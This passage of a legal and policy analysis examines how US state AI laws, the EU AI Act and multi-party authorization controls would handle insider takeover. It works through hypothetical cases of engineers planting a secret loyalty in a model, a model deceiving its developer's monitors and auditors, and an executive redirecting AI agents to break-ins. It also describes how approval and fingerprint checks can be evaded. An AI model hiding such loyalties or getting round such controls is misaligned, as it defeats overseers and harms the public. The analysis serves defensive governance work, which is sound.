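The remaining item on the list is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The drafters were probably thinking of an AI system that no one controls. A secretly loyal model evades the control of almost everyone but still serves someone, and it is unclear from the definition whether such a model qualifies.

The hidden-loyalty case is the easier one. The developer is the company, and the two engineers are employees acting against its wishes. If the model works for one of them whenever it can do so unnoticed, the company has lost control of it in a fairly ordinary sense. The engineers had no authority to decide whom the model should serve, so the company's lawyer would have a weak argument if they replied that the model is not "evading" anything because it is doing what two of the company's own staff trained it to do.

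Suppose the chief executive ordered the training. He normally speaks for the company, so a model that obeys him appears to be under the developer's control. The board could object that the company is a separate legal person and that he was acting for himself. Someone would then have to prove that he exceeded his authority, which is the same problem that arises under computer-crime law.

The best argument for bringing a chief executive's secret loyalty within the definition seems to rest on the words "or user". Once the company has released the model, a ministry or a bank may be using it, and neither agreed to let it serve the chief executive. If the model secretly works against the ministry's instructions, it arguably evades its user's control, whoever ordered the loyalty. But this argument depends on somebody else using the model, so it hardly applies to a loyal model that only the chief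 executive uses.

### Critical safety incidents and the word "unauthorized"

All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents. One kind, "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, seems to fit insider threats, but developers have to report it only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Published summaries differ on this point because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The Business and Professions Code definition, which governs companies' reports, requires death or bodily injury. The Labor Code definition, which governs employee protection, also counts damage to or loss of property. LawAI quotes the Labor Code version because its subject is whistleblowing. If an intruder stole a model's weights and used them to drain a bank's accounts, that would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the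 theft alone would not require the company to report it. New York and Illinois use only the narrower wording.

The word "unauthorized" excludes the private-access case, since the chief executive authorised the access. It probably includes the hidden-loyalty case, because the engineers had permission to alter models, but not for private ends. Even so, this provision would not require the company to tell the state about tampering it found before anyone was hurt.

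A different provision requires developers to report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the company's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody has been injured. The provision seems to cover a model that hides its loyalty during the company's routine checks, provided the company can see how that loyalty might lead to 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

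However, the deception does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception makes sense for researchers who try to provoke deception. But if auditors build a test to expose hidden loyalties and the model lies to them, the company could say that the lie occurred in such an evaluation and that it has nothing to report until it finds the same behaviour somewhere else.

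The same provision could apply to the redirected-agents case if the executive told his agents to disguise their work from the company's monitors. The model would then be deceiving the developer on one man's orders, though whether the provision covers that again depends on who the developer is. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a company may be slow to discover something its own executive is hiding.

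### What a safety framework must cover

Every large developer's framework must address ten subjects. The one that comes closest to covering insider takeover is how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The framework must also address the internal governance that ensures the company carries it out, and how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

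The legislators expressly included "internal" parties in the statute, so they had insiders in mind. The provision plainly covers the two engineers, who modified an unreleased model without permission. A framework that addressed only foreign hackers would not comply.

However, the wording covers only changing or moving the weights. The chief executive in the private-access case and the executive who redirected the agents only used the models. The word "unauthorized" also appears again, so the framework does not have to protect the weights from anyone the company has authorised to alter them.

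The law also leaves the content of these practices to the developer. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. An invented developer could publish this:

> Only authorised staff may modify or transfer unreleased model weights. The chief executive, or a person he appoints, grants authorisation. Our systems record each modification and transfer. The chief executive is responsible for carrying out this framework and reports on it to the board once a year.

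This passage covers internal as well as external parties and describes some governance. It does not specify who may use a model without guardrails or whether anyone logs that use. It also lets the chief executive authorise himself and then report to the board on his own conduct. California's attorney general might argue that a practice with this exception does not secure the weights. The company could reply that a change is not "unauthorized" if the chief executive has authorised the person making it. The company would probably win on the statute's wording.

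New York requires a little more, since a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. An early version of SB 53 would also have required "specific detail", according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the enacted text does not. More detail would help readers spot a bad rule, but requiring it does not stop a developer from adopting one. Developers may also redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A chief executive could claim, perhaps correctly, that the list of people with special access is a security matter.

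Still, a developer has to keep the serious promises it makes in its framework. If a company commits there to logging every use of a guardrail-free model, unlogged access by its chief executive would breach the framework, and a public claim that the company was complying could be a second violation. The state could then enforce what had been a voluntary policy. General law lacks such a rule, and it exists here only if the company has chosen to write it.

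The chief executive could rewrite the promise, but the company would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute does not require it to publish before the change takes effect, so he might have nearly a month of unlogged use before the public learned of the change. After that he would need an explanation that his staff, board and journalists would believe. Executives can keep their jobs after giving an unconvincing explanation, but other people would at least know what to investigate.

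A state can act on a breach only if someone notices it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. In the private-access case, there is no log to serve as evidence of the breach, so the engineer who objected may be the only person likely to tell the state.

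The ban on false statements is of limited use in the hidden-loyalty case. The company wrongly assures everyone that its model is safe, but the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the company was deceived too. It could still be liable if it promised in its framework to check training data and nobody did. In New York, the company may also argue that someone else, here the engineers, was responsible for any resulting harm.

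### The three cases and one amendment

The table shows how the statutes would apply to each case, assuming the facts came to light.

| Case | California, in force | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Illinois, mostly from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private access | Lawful unless the framework promises to log or restrict such use | As in California, but the framework must be detailed | As in California, but no framework duty until 2028 |
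| Hidden loyalty | Framework must address unauthorised changes to unreleased weights. Company must report tampering that injures someone, or deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | As in California, with 72 hours to report | Reporting within 72 hours from 2027, framework duty from 2028 |
| Redirected agents | Mostly outside. Break-ins count as a catastrophic risk only if the agents lack meaningful supervision and could cause enough harm | As in California | As in California, but no framework duty until 2028 |

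If legislators make only one change, they should add political takeover to the definition of catastrophic risk. The new wording might cover a foreseeable and material risk that any person, including the developer's own officers and employees, will use or alter a frontier model to gain or keep governmental power unlawfully. This risk should count without meeting the existing thresholds, so that nobody has to predict 50 casualties or treat a long campaign as a single incident.

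A simpler amendment would delete the words about human oversight, which would answer LawAI's criticism and cover cyberattacks that an executive directs closely. But it would leave the harm threshold unchanged, so a bloodless takeover would still not be covered. Deleting "unauthorized" from the provision on weights would make developers address changes that the chief executive had approved, but it would not address an executive who uses the model without changing its weights.

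Changing the definition would affect nearly every other duty in the statutes, because those duties depend on it. A developer would have to explain in its framework how it manages the risk that its own chief executive will misuse the model. If the company found a secret loyalty designed to help someone take power illegally, the rule on deceptive models could require a report even if the company had not forecast any deaths. Break-ins at the ministry and the opposition party could count even if the executive supervised every step. His smear campaigns would count only if they used unlawful means. The law should probably go no further than that, since companies and their owners are allowed to take part in politics.

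The amendment would require a developer to publicly address the risk from its chief executive, which it does not have to do at present. The developer's framework could still be weak, since the developer could acknowledge the risk and write that it trusts the chief executive.

No existing review is likely to produce this change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only to those that determine which models and developers the Act covers. New York could take a smaller step more quickly, because the office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting and publication requirements by regulation. It could try to use that power to make developers disclose who can use a guardrail-free model without being logged, although a developer might challenge the rule for going beyond the Act's concern with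 catastrophic risk.

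## What does the EU AI Act require against insiders?

Like the American state laws, the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not mention political takeover by insiders. But most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice for complying with the Act, and the Code lists "senior management" as an example of an insider threat. How much this helps depends on what the Code would stop a senior manager from doing and whether the Act applies to unreleased models.

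### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the businesses that build on the model and the people who use it. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

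Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of these models to test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" that may come from a model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on.

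The company owes all of these duties. If a chief executive causes it to breach them, the company may be fined, but the chief executive commits no offence under the Act.

### Who has signed the Code, and which risks it covers

Article 55 lets a company rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. The current code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has a safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

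By August 2025, signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (European Commission, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
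- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers".

Neither misuse by the developer's own leaders nor concentration of power is one of them. Concentration of power does appear in a longer list of examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they look for further risks. A company therefore has to consider it, but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk of the particular model. Its lawyers could say that one executive's secret use of a model doesn't spread across any value chain. The AI Office could point to the features that, according to Samwald and colleagues, contribute to a systemic risk. Two of these fit a seizure of power rather well, namely that a few people can trigger the harm and that it is hard to reverse.

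Even without counting concentration of power, the four compulsory risks cover more of an insider's likely methods than SB 53 does. The entry on cyberattacks has no exception for attacks that a human supervises, and the entry on manipulation fits much of what a bloodless takeover would involve. Neither entry requires a minimum number of deaths. The entry on loss of control raises the same question about secretly loyal models as SB 53 does.

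The Code also defines "use" of a model to include use by the company that made it. "Model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions with few or no safety measures. A signatory therefore can't leave a version without safety measures out of the assessment just because customers will never see it.

The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The five-day deadline applies when an unauthorised person gains access to the weights, even if no one is hurt.

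### Would the security measures bind a chief executive?

The Code requires every signatory to decide which attackers its security should withstand, including insider threats. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats as hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and their first example is senior management.

But the same commitment aims to prevent theft and "unauthorised" releases and access, so the chief executive in the private-access case would argue, as he would in California, that he authorised himself. His argument is weaker here, because naming senior management as a threat would achieve little if rank alone made access legitimate, and signatories accept that they must read the Code in light of its purpose. Nobody has tested this, though, and the individual measures differ considerably in how they would affect him.

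| Measure | Staff | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Register of every place that stores unreleased weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | Exposes an engineer who takes a copy | Exposes him too, unless he can have the alerts switched off |
| Access to unreleased weights only for people and software that require it, with a check at least every six months | Binds them | Covers him as written, but the Code does not name who decides what he requires |
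| A limit on how many people have less protected access to the weights | Excludes most of them | Limits the number, and he can be one of the few |
| Background checks on employees and contractors who might read or alter the weights | Binds them | May cover him, but people who work for him would run the check |
| Checks of training data for signs of tampering | Binds anyone who supplies data | Binds him only if the checkers can refuse an order to stop |
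| Periodic tests of staff integrity | Binds them | Unlikely to reach him unless the board insists |

The rule on access is the most useful of these against a chief executive, because its stated aim is to prevent "unnecessary" access. He can authorise himself, but would find it harder to show that he needs a guardrail-free model to discuss a lawsuit. The rule probably covers people who only send requests to an unreleased model, since it applies to weights "while in use" and one of the suggested protections is a limit on the rate of output. However, the Code does not expressly require the company to log those requests.

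Signatories may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. They need independent outside reviews of their security only if they judge their own expertise to be inadequate.

The Code also requires a signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing how it handles systemic risk, managing that risk, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and assuring the board or a similar body that the arrangements work. It can do this by giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products. An internal audit chief, or someone similar, reports to the board.

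Unlike the technical measures, this arrangement puts somebody above the chief executive. It would also stop the head of research from being the only executive who checks the risks of his own work. But as Samwald and colleagues describe it, the arrangement would not prevent a chief executive from choosing the risk officer, setting his pay or dismissing him. It is also only one accepted way to comply, so a company could propose another.

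### Does the Act cover a model that never leaves the company?

Once a company has put a model on the EU market, it must assess the risks from that model's use, including the company's own use. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that the company keeps to itself. Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, the fullest analysis of the issue. He works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

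The argument against coverage starts with Article 2, which sets out the Act's scope. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". But for general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing them on the market. The different wording looks deliberate, because an AI system is more than a model: it also includes the software that lets people use the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, states that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

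Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a bare model, because a model needs an interface, tools and permissions to do useful work, and these make it part of a system. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a company's model should be treated as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act would then cover a model used in an internal coding agent.

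The same recital of the EU AI Act exempts a company's own model if it serves "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) combines the two sentences to exclude models with systemic risk from the exemption.

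This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on Recital 97, and recitals cannot override the articles of an EU law. A company could use that rule against Pistillo, who applies it himself when he rejects a broad reading of a different recital, on research. He would answer that a recital may still clarify what an article means, as the EU's Court of Justice has accepted. A court would then have to decide whether Recital 97 clarifies the words "placing on the market" or extends their meaning. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

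He also considers a simpler reading, in which "placing on the market" includes any use in a business context. He admits that this strains the phrase's ordinary meaning and nearly erases the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an earlier Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. It found that "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of them, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. This supports applying the Act's rules on systems to internal use, since those rules cover anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority. It gives less support for applying Article 55 to internal use, because the duties there belong to providers of models and the disputed phrase is "placing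 on the market".

The European Commission has since moved towards covering internal use. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market, as Pistillo notes. The Commission's *General FAQ* puts this more narrowly, referring to internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines aren't binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Even under the narrower wording, a developer whose internal model writes most of the code for its products would struggle to argue that the model isn't essential to providing them.

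One of the Act's two remaining exclusions covers models or systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, borrowing from EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to small quantities under controlled conditions and puts product development in a separate category. On his reading, the exclusion would cover models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them, but not tools for training the company's next product. He concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since some pure science, such as the work at CERN, is enormous. A model without guardrails that a company keeps for research might qualify on some readings, but research would stop being its sole purpose once the chief executive used it for lawsuits.

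The other exclusion covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. It is unclear how much training this includes.

The Act's territorial limits may matter more than either exclusion. Using one's own system counts as putting it into service only if the use is "in the Union". Pistillo suggests that use by staff in a developer's European offices could qualify, and that the Act could also apply if a company ran a system abroad and sent its output to staff in Europe. A chief executive in San Francisco who is the only user of an unreleased model on American servers is probably neither using it in the Union nor sending its output there.

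### What the Commission can do

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also order a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, which is more useful than a recall if the company has never released the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

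As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or a formal finding against a frontier developer under these powers. It has had them for only four months, so this is weak evidence about how strict it will be. The Code's drafting chairs had asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people because they thought it was too small for the work.

### The three cases under EU rules

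In the private-access case, the Act itself does not forbid unlogged use. If the Act covers the model and the company has signed the Code, the company should have prevented the chief executive's access, which looks unnecessary. The Code also applies to development before release, so a company preparing the model for the EU market could not ignore the period when the model was used only internally. At release, the company must send the AI Office a report that describes how the model has been used, including in developing other models. Without logs, the staff who write that report may not know how the model was used.

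The Code handles the hidden-loyalty case best. Signatories must check training data for tampering and protect the training process against sabotage by insiders. The training run may fall under the exclusion for development work, but the duties apply once the company releases the model. If the company then discovers the hidden loyalty, its earlier explanation of why the risks were acceptable no longer holds. It must revise its report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, even if nobody has been hurt.

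The European Commission considers that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, which supports Pistillo's argument in the redirected-agents case. The executive's targets also matter. If his agents are smearing European politicians or probing a European ministry, the company can hardly claim that its internal use doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU. If every target is American, the company could argue that Article 55 concerns only risks at Union level. Either way, the Code requires the company to assess what the model could do in cyberattacks and manipulation, but it has no specific rule on who may assign agents to which projects.

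SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and the Act is less clear on this. On most other points, a company that follows the Code has to do more than SB 53 requires. It must consider manipulation and human-directed cyberattacks, report the theft of weights even if no one has been injured, and treat its senior managers as possible attackers. Signing the Code is voluntary, whereas SB 53 binds every developer above its thresholds. But the largest fine for a single breach of SB 53 is $1 million, and a big developer that ignored Article 55 of the Act could owe several hundred times as much.

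## Can the law require several people to approve access and changes to a model?

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU's Code of Practice limits who may access them. Neither expressly requires a second person to approve what an insider does with a model. Some developers already require this for a few sensitive actions. A legislature could make it compulsory, since regulators already impose similar rules on nuclear material. It would be harder to write a rule that still works when the person making the request employs the people who must approve it.

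### How an approval system works

Multi-party authorization means that a sensitive action cannot go ahead until two or more people have approved it. To prevent a takeover by insiders, the actions that most need it are:

- copying the weights, because whoever has a copy can run or alter the model beyond the company's controls;
- running a guardrail-free version of the model;
- starting or altering a training run, which is when an insider could plant a secret loyalty;
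- changing logs or permissions, because anyone who can do that alone can exempt himself from everything else.

Engineers call these "k of n" rules, where n people are entitled to approve a request and any k of them are enough. Under a two-of-five rule, for example, any two of the five can approve it.

1. An employee files a request that names the model version, the action, the reason and how long he needs.
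2. The system sends the request to the five approvers, leaving him out if he is one of them.
3. Each approver who agrees signs the request digitally with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to approve in someone else's name.
4. The machine guarding the weights checks for valid signatures from two different people on exactly this request. If anyone has since changed the request, the signatures no longer match.
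5. The machine allows the action, records it and withdraws permission when the time runs out.

Somebody has to administer this software, and an administrator who can lower the number of required approvals from two to one can act alone. Several people therefore have to approve changes to the approval system too.

A company can also encrypt the weights with a key that no single person holds. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a method for this in 1979. To share a secret number *s* so that any k of n people can recover it, choose a random polynomial

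f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

and give person number i the value f(i). (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number.) If k is two, the polynomial is a straight line and *s* is the point where it crosses the vertical axis. Two people's points fix the line. One person's point is consistent with every possible value of *s*, so it reveals nothing. This binds a chief executive as firmly as an intern, as long as he holds fewer than k shares. But it can't stop him from ordering two of the five to use theirs.

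### Separate teams and fingerprints

Requiring approval from two people gives no protection if the two are plotting together. In the hidden-loyalty case, if any two members of the post-training team can approve a training run, the two engineers can approve their own.

Separation of duties guards against collusion between two engineers. One team might prepare the training data, another run the training and a third test the result, with each team supplying an approver. The two engineers would then need an accomplice on another team, or would have to get their material past someone who wasn't involved. Forethought proposes keeping different human teams in control of different stages even after AI can do all the development work.

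Code review by several people helps in the same way, but reviewers have to check the training data as well as the code. A model might acquire a loyalty from a modest number of examples in a very large file, even if the program that reads the file is ordinary.

A program can fingerprint the weights by running the whole file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file produce the original string. Forethought suggests saving the fingerprint in several safe places and checking the weights against it regularly. At least one of those places should be outside the chief executive's control, because otherwise he could replace every copy of the fingerprint along with the model.

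The check detects only changes made after the company took the fingerprint. If the engineers trained the model to be secretly loyal to them before then, the corrupted model will match the fingerprint. Authorised fine-tuning also changes the fingerprint, so the company needs records linking each version to the previous one, the data used and the people who approved the change.

A matching file in storage also doesn't prove that the company's servers are running that file. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its earlier safety targets, describes the concern that attackers might modify a model after training to serve their own goals. By October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, it began digitally signing all internal traffic of model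 outputs, which exposed one harmless fault. Checking outputs this way could expose an executive who secretly swapped in a different model, but it would not affect one who used the approved model for bad purposes.

### What RAND recommended and what developers have adopted

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from a US research organisation, gave the most detailed early advice on these controls. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers described five levels of security, of which the third is the lowest that should withstand insiders.

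At that level, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy of the weights. At least two people must approve every change to sensitive code, with no "force submit" button or other way to bypass approval. RAND also proposed letting at most 20 people make copies and giving no one permanent access. Sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that avoids the usual monitoring. The chief executive in the private-access case orders an interface of this kind.

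However, RAND considered only the theft of weights and expressly excluded tampering with models and the misuse of legitimate access. It included a senior executive among the approvers without suggesting that the executive might be the threat. Its fourth level comes closer to addressing that threat because it calls for vetting investors and others in positions of influence, and for a security team with the power to put security first when other parts of the company object.

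OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted some form of multi-party authorization. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI requires it for access to unreleased weights and for changes to infrastructure. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* adds that, in the company's general system for granting access, a request needs several approvers only if the policy for that role requires them.

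In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that might help someone build chemical or biological weapons. It reported at the time that any employee who needed access to model weights had to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation, which expired automatically. The same report lists "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do, so there were evidently some ways round the controls.

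It also excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope. Anthropic defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover the people who are eligible to use the approval system. Until 14 May 2025 the policy had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. Two-party approval still hinders such an insider, but Anthropic did not promise that it would be enough to stop one.

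Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap is more ambitious. The company wants to be able to detect insiders who manipulate training, and by July 2027 it plans to greatly strengthen its systems against attempts to compromise weights or training. Anthropic set these goals itself and can change them.

### Two-person rules for weapons, banks and pathogens

The US Defense Department's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires at least two authorised people to be present, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. In an underground missile launch centre, the two officers' switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. For plants that hold weapons-grade material, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines the rule with separation of duties. Two people must scan and seal each container of contaminated waste before it leaves, and neither may have access to the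 areas where the plant processes or stores weapons-grade material.

As far as the public knows, no one has ever stolen an American nuclear weapon or launched one without authority, though it is hard to say how much this rule contributed. Involving several people has not always prevented mistakes. In August 2007, a bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear-armed missiles that everyone believed were unarmed. Several crews in turn had failed to make the required checks, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about 36 hours.

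The two-person rule also doesn't apply to the US president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

Banks call approval by more than one person "dual control". US regulators' guidelines on protecting customer information tell each bank to consider "dual control procedures" and "segregation of duties", and to adopt them if it finds them appropriate. If a rule for frontier developers used the same wording, a developer could comply by considering these controls and deciding against them. EU banking law is firmer, but its requirement concerns who runs the bank. Under Article 13 of the Capital Requirements Directive, a bank can get a licence only if at least two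 people effectively direct its business.

Banking also has well-documented failures. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that settled and recorded the trades, so he could hide the losses. Internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that the bank split the two jobs. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, and all three had misunderstood the same software setting.

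US rules on dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, give the federal government part of the decision about who gets access. This is more useful against a chief executive than requiring a second person in the laboratory, which the rules generally don't do. Nobody may handle a listed pathogen until the government has approved them, after a check by the FBI. A person counts as having access if they have "the ability to gain possession", even if they never use it. At a private company, anyone who manages this work or the people doing it also needs federal approval.

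Congress tightened these rules after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax as part of his job. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the case shows that screening people once does little good if they are then left alone with the material. The rules now require continuing assessment of people who work with the most dangerous agents.

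Not all of this transfers to AI. A warhead is a single object that takes a crew to move, while an insider can copy weights or use a model from his desk. Missile crews follow a fixed procedure, so an officer can recognise a wrong step, whereas researchers change how they train models all the time. A developer can still require approvers to understand what they are approving, as the Defense Department does. A legislature can also require outside approval and apply the rules to executives, as the pathogen rules do.

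### Why the number of approvers matters less than who can dismiss them

The protection from requiring two approvers depends heavily on their independence. Suppose that both must agree to an improper request, and that each would give in with a probability of 10%. If they decide independently, both give in 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that both report to the executive making the request, and that there is a 30% chance his pressure makes both give in. In the other 70% of cases, they decide independently as before. The probability that both approve is now 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307, or about 31%.

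Adding a third approver who reports to the same executive hardly helps, because the pressure works on all three. It helps a great deal to replace one of the original two with someone the executive cannot dismiss. If that outsider still gives in 10% of the time, whatever the executive does, the probability that both approvers give in is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037.

| Approvers | Chance that all give in |
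|---|---|
| Two, with no pressure from above | 1% |
| Two under the same executive | 31% |
| Three under the same executive | 30% |
| Two, one of them beyond his reach | 4% |

These probabilities are invented, and an outsider might also be the executive's friend or hope for a job from him. But pressure from above will matter more than the number of approvers unless such pressure is very rare.

A long list of possible approvers can make things worse. If any two of ten people may approve a request, each agrees with a probability of 0.1, and the executive can ask them all, the chance that at least two agree is about 26%, even if the executive applies no pressure. The system should therefore choose the approvers itself and treat a refusal as final, or at least show it to whoever is asked next.

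### A model clause

A statute could put these points together in a clause such as this:

> 1. A large frontier developer shall ensure, by technical means, that no one can do any of the following to a frontier model until at least two approvers have approved that specific action:
>    (a) copy or move its complete weights;
>    (b) use a guardrail-free version, or use any version outside the developer's ordinary logging;
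>    (c) start or alter a training run for a model intended for release or for internal use beyond research, or transfer a research model to either purpose;
>    (d) alter or disable a log, a stored fingerprint, an access permission or the system that enforces this section.
> 2. At least one approver (the "independent approver") must be outside the chain of command of every executive who requests or would benefit from the action. No such executive may appoint, dismiss, discipline or set the pay of that approver.
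> 3. If delay would create a serious risk of death, injury or theft of a model, one approver may approve an action needed to contain that risk. The approval lapses after 24 hours. The independent approver shall review the action within 72 hours and record whether it was justified. This exception does not permit anyone to disable a log.
> 4. No officer, including the chief executive, may override a refusal or penalise an approver for one.

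Every executive's chain of command normally leads to the chief executive, so the second paragraph requires someone who answers to another body, such as the independent directors. This person needs enough technical knowledge and time to judge the requests. The clause uses the words "would benefit" because an executive could otherwise have a subordinate make the request for him.

In the private-access case, the chief executive would now need approval to use the guardrail-free model and to avoid the log. The head of infrastructure might still agree, but the independent approver could point out that discussing lawsuits doesn't require a model that will help with weapons, and could offer the chief executive the ordinary version with a confidential log.

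Under the clause, the two engineers in the hidden-loyalty case could no longer approve their own run and would have to show their training material to an independent approver. They could still deceive the approver, since they have recorded the work as routine. The clause's value depends on how well the approver can spot what is wrong with the material.

The clause barely affects the redirected-agents case, because the executive uses ordinary models, leaves the logs running and assigns agents he is entitled to assign. Legislators could add a fifth action to the clause, such as giving one project more than a set share of the company's computing power, but the executive could split the work into smaller projects with equally unremarkable names.

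Someone also has to check that the system works as described. Forethought proposes that a designated team try to get unauthorised access to guardrail-free models and to plant secret loyalties, in conditions that are as realistic as possible. To test this clause, one member of the team should play a chief executive who applies pressure.

### Routine fine-tuning and the cost to research

If the clause covered every training run, it would probably fail in practice because approvers would soon approve runs without reading the requests. Suppose a developer starts 500 fine-tuning runs a day and two approvers each spend five minutes on every one. The reviews would take more than 83 hours a day, about ten people's full-time work, and five minutes is too short to find a few bad examples in a large data set.

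The draft therefore exempts routine research and requires approval when a model leaves the research environment. This is much less burdensome, but it leaves a gap. A researcher can fine-tune away a model's refusals in an afternoon. Paragraph 1(b) requires approval to use the resulting guardrail-free model, but the system may not detect that the guardrails are gone unless somebody tests it. A developer could partly close the gap by logging all use of research models and treating any newly fine-tuned version as guardrail-free until a test shows otherwise.

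RAND suggested a way to let researchers fine-tune models without reading the weights. Researchers would send data through one function and training corrections through another, while the weights stayed on a protected server. This would make copying the weights harder, but would not stop a researcher from deliberately training the model badly. RAND acknowledged that many existing workflows need full access to the weights, including those that use popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally.

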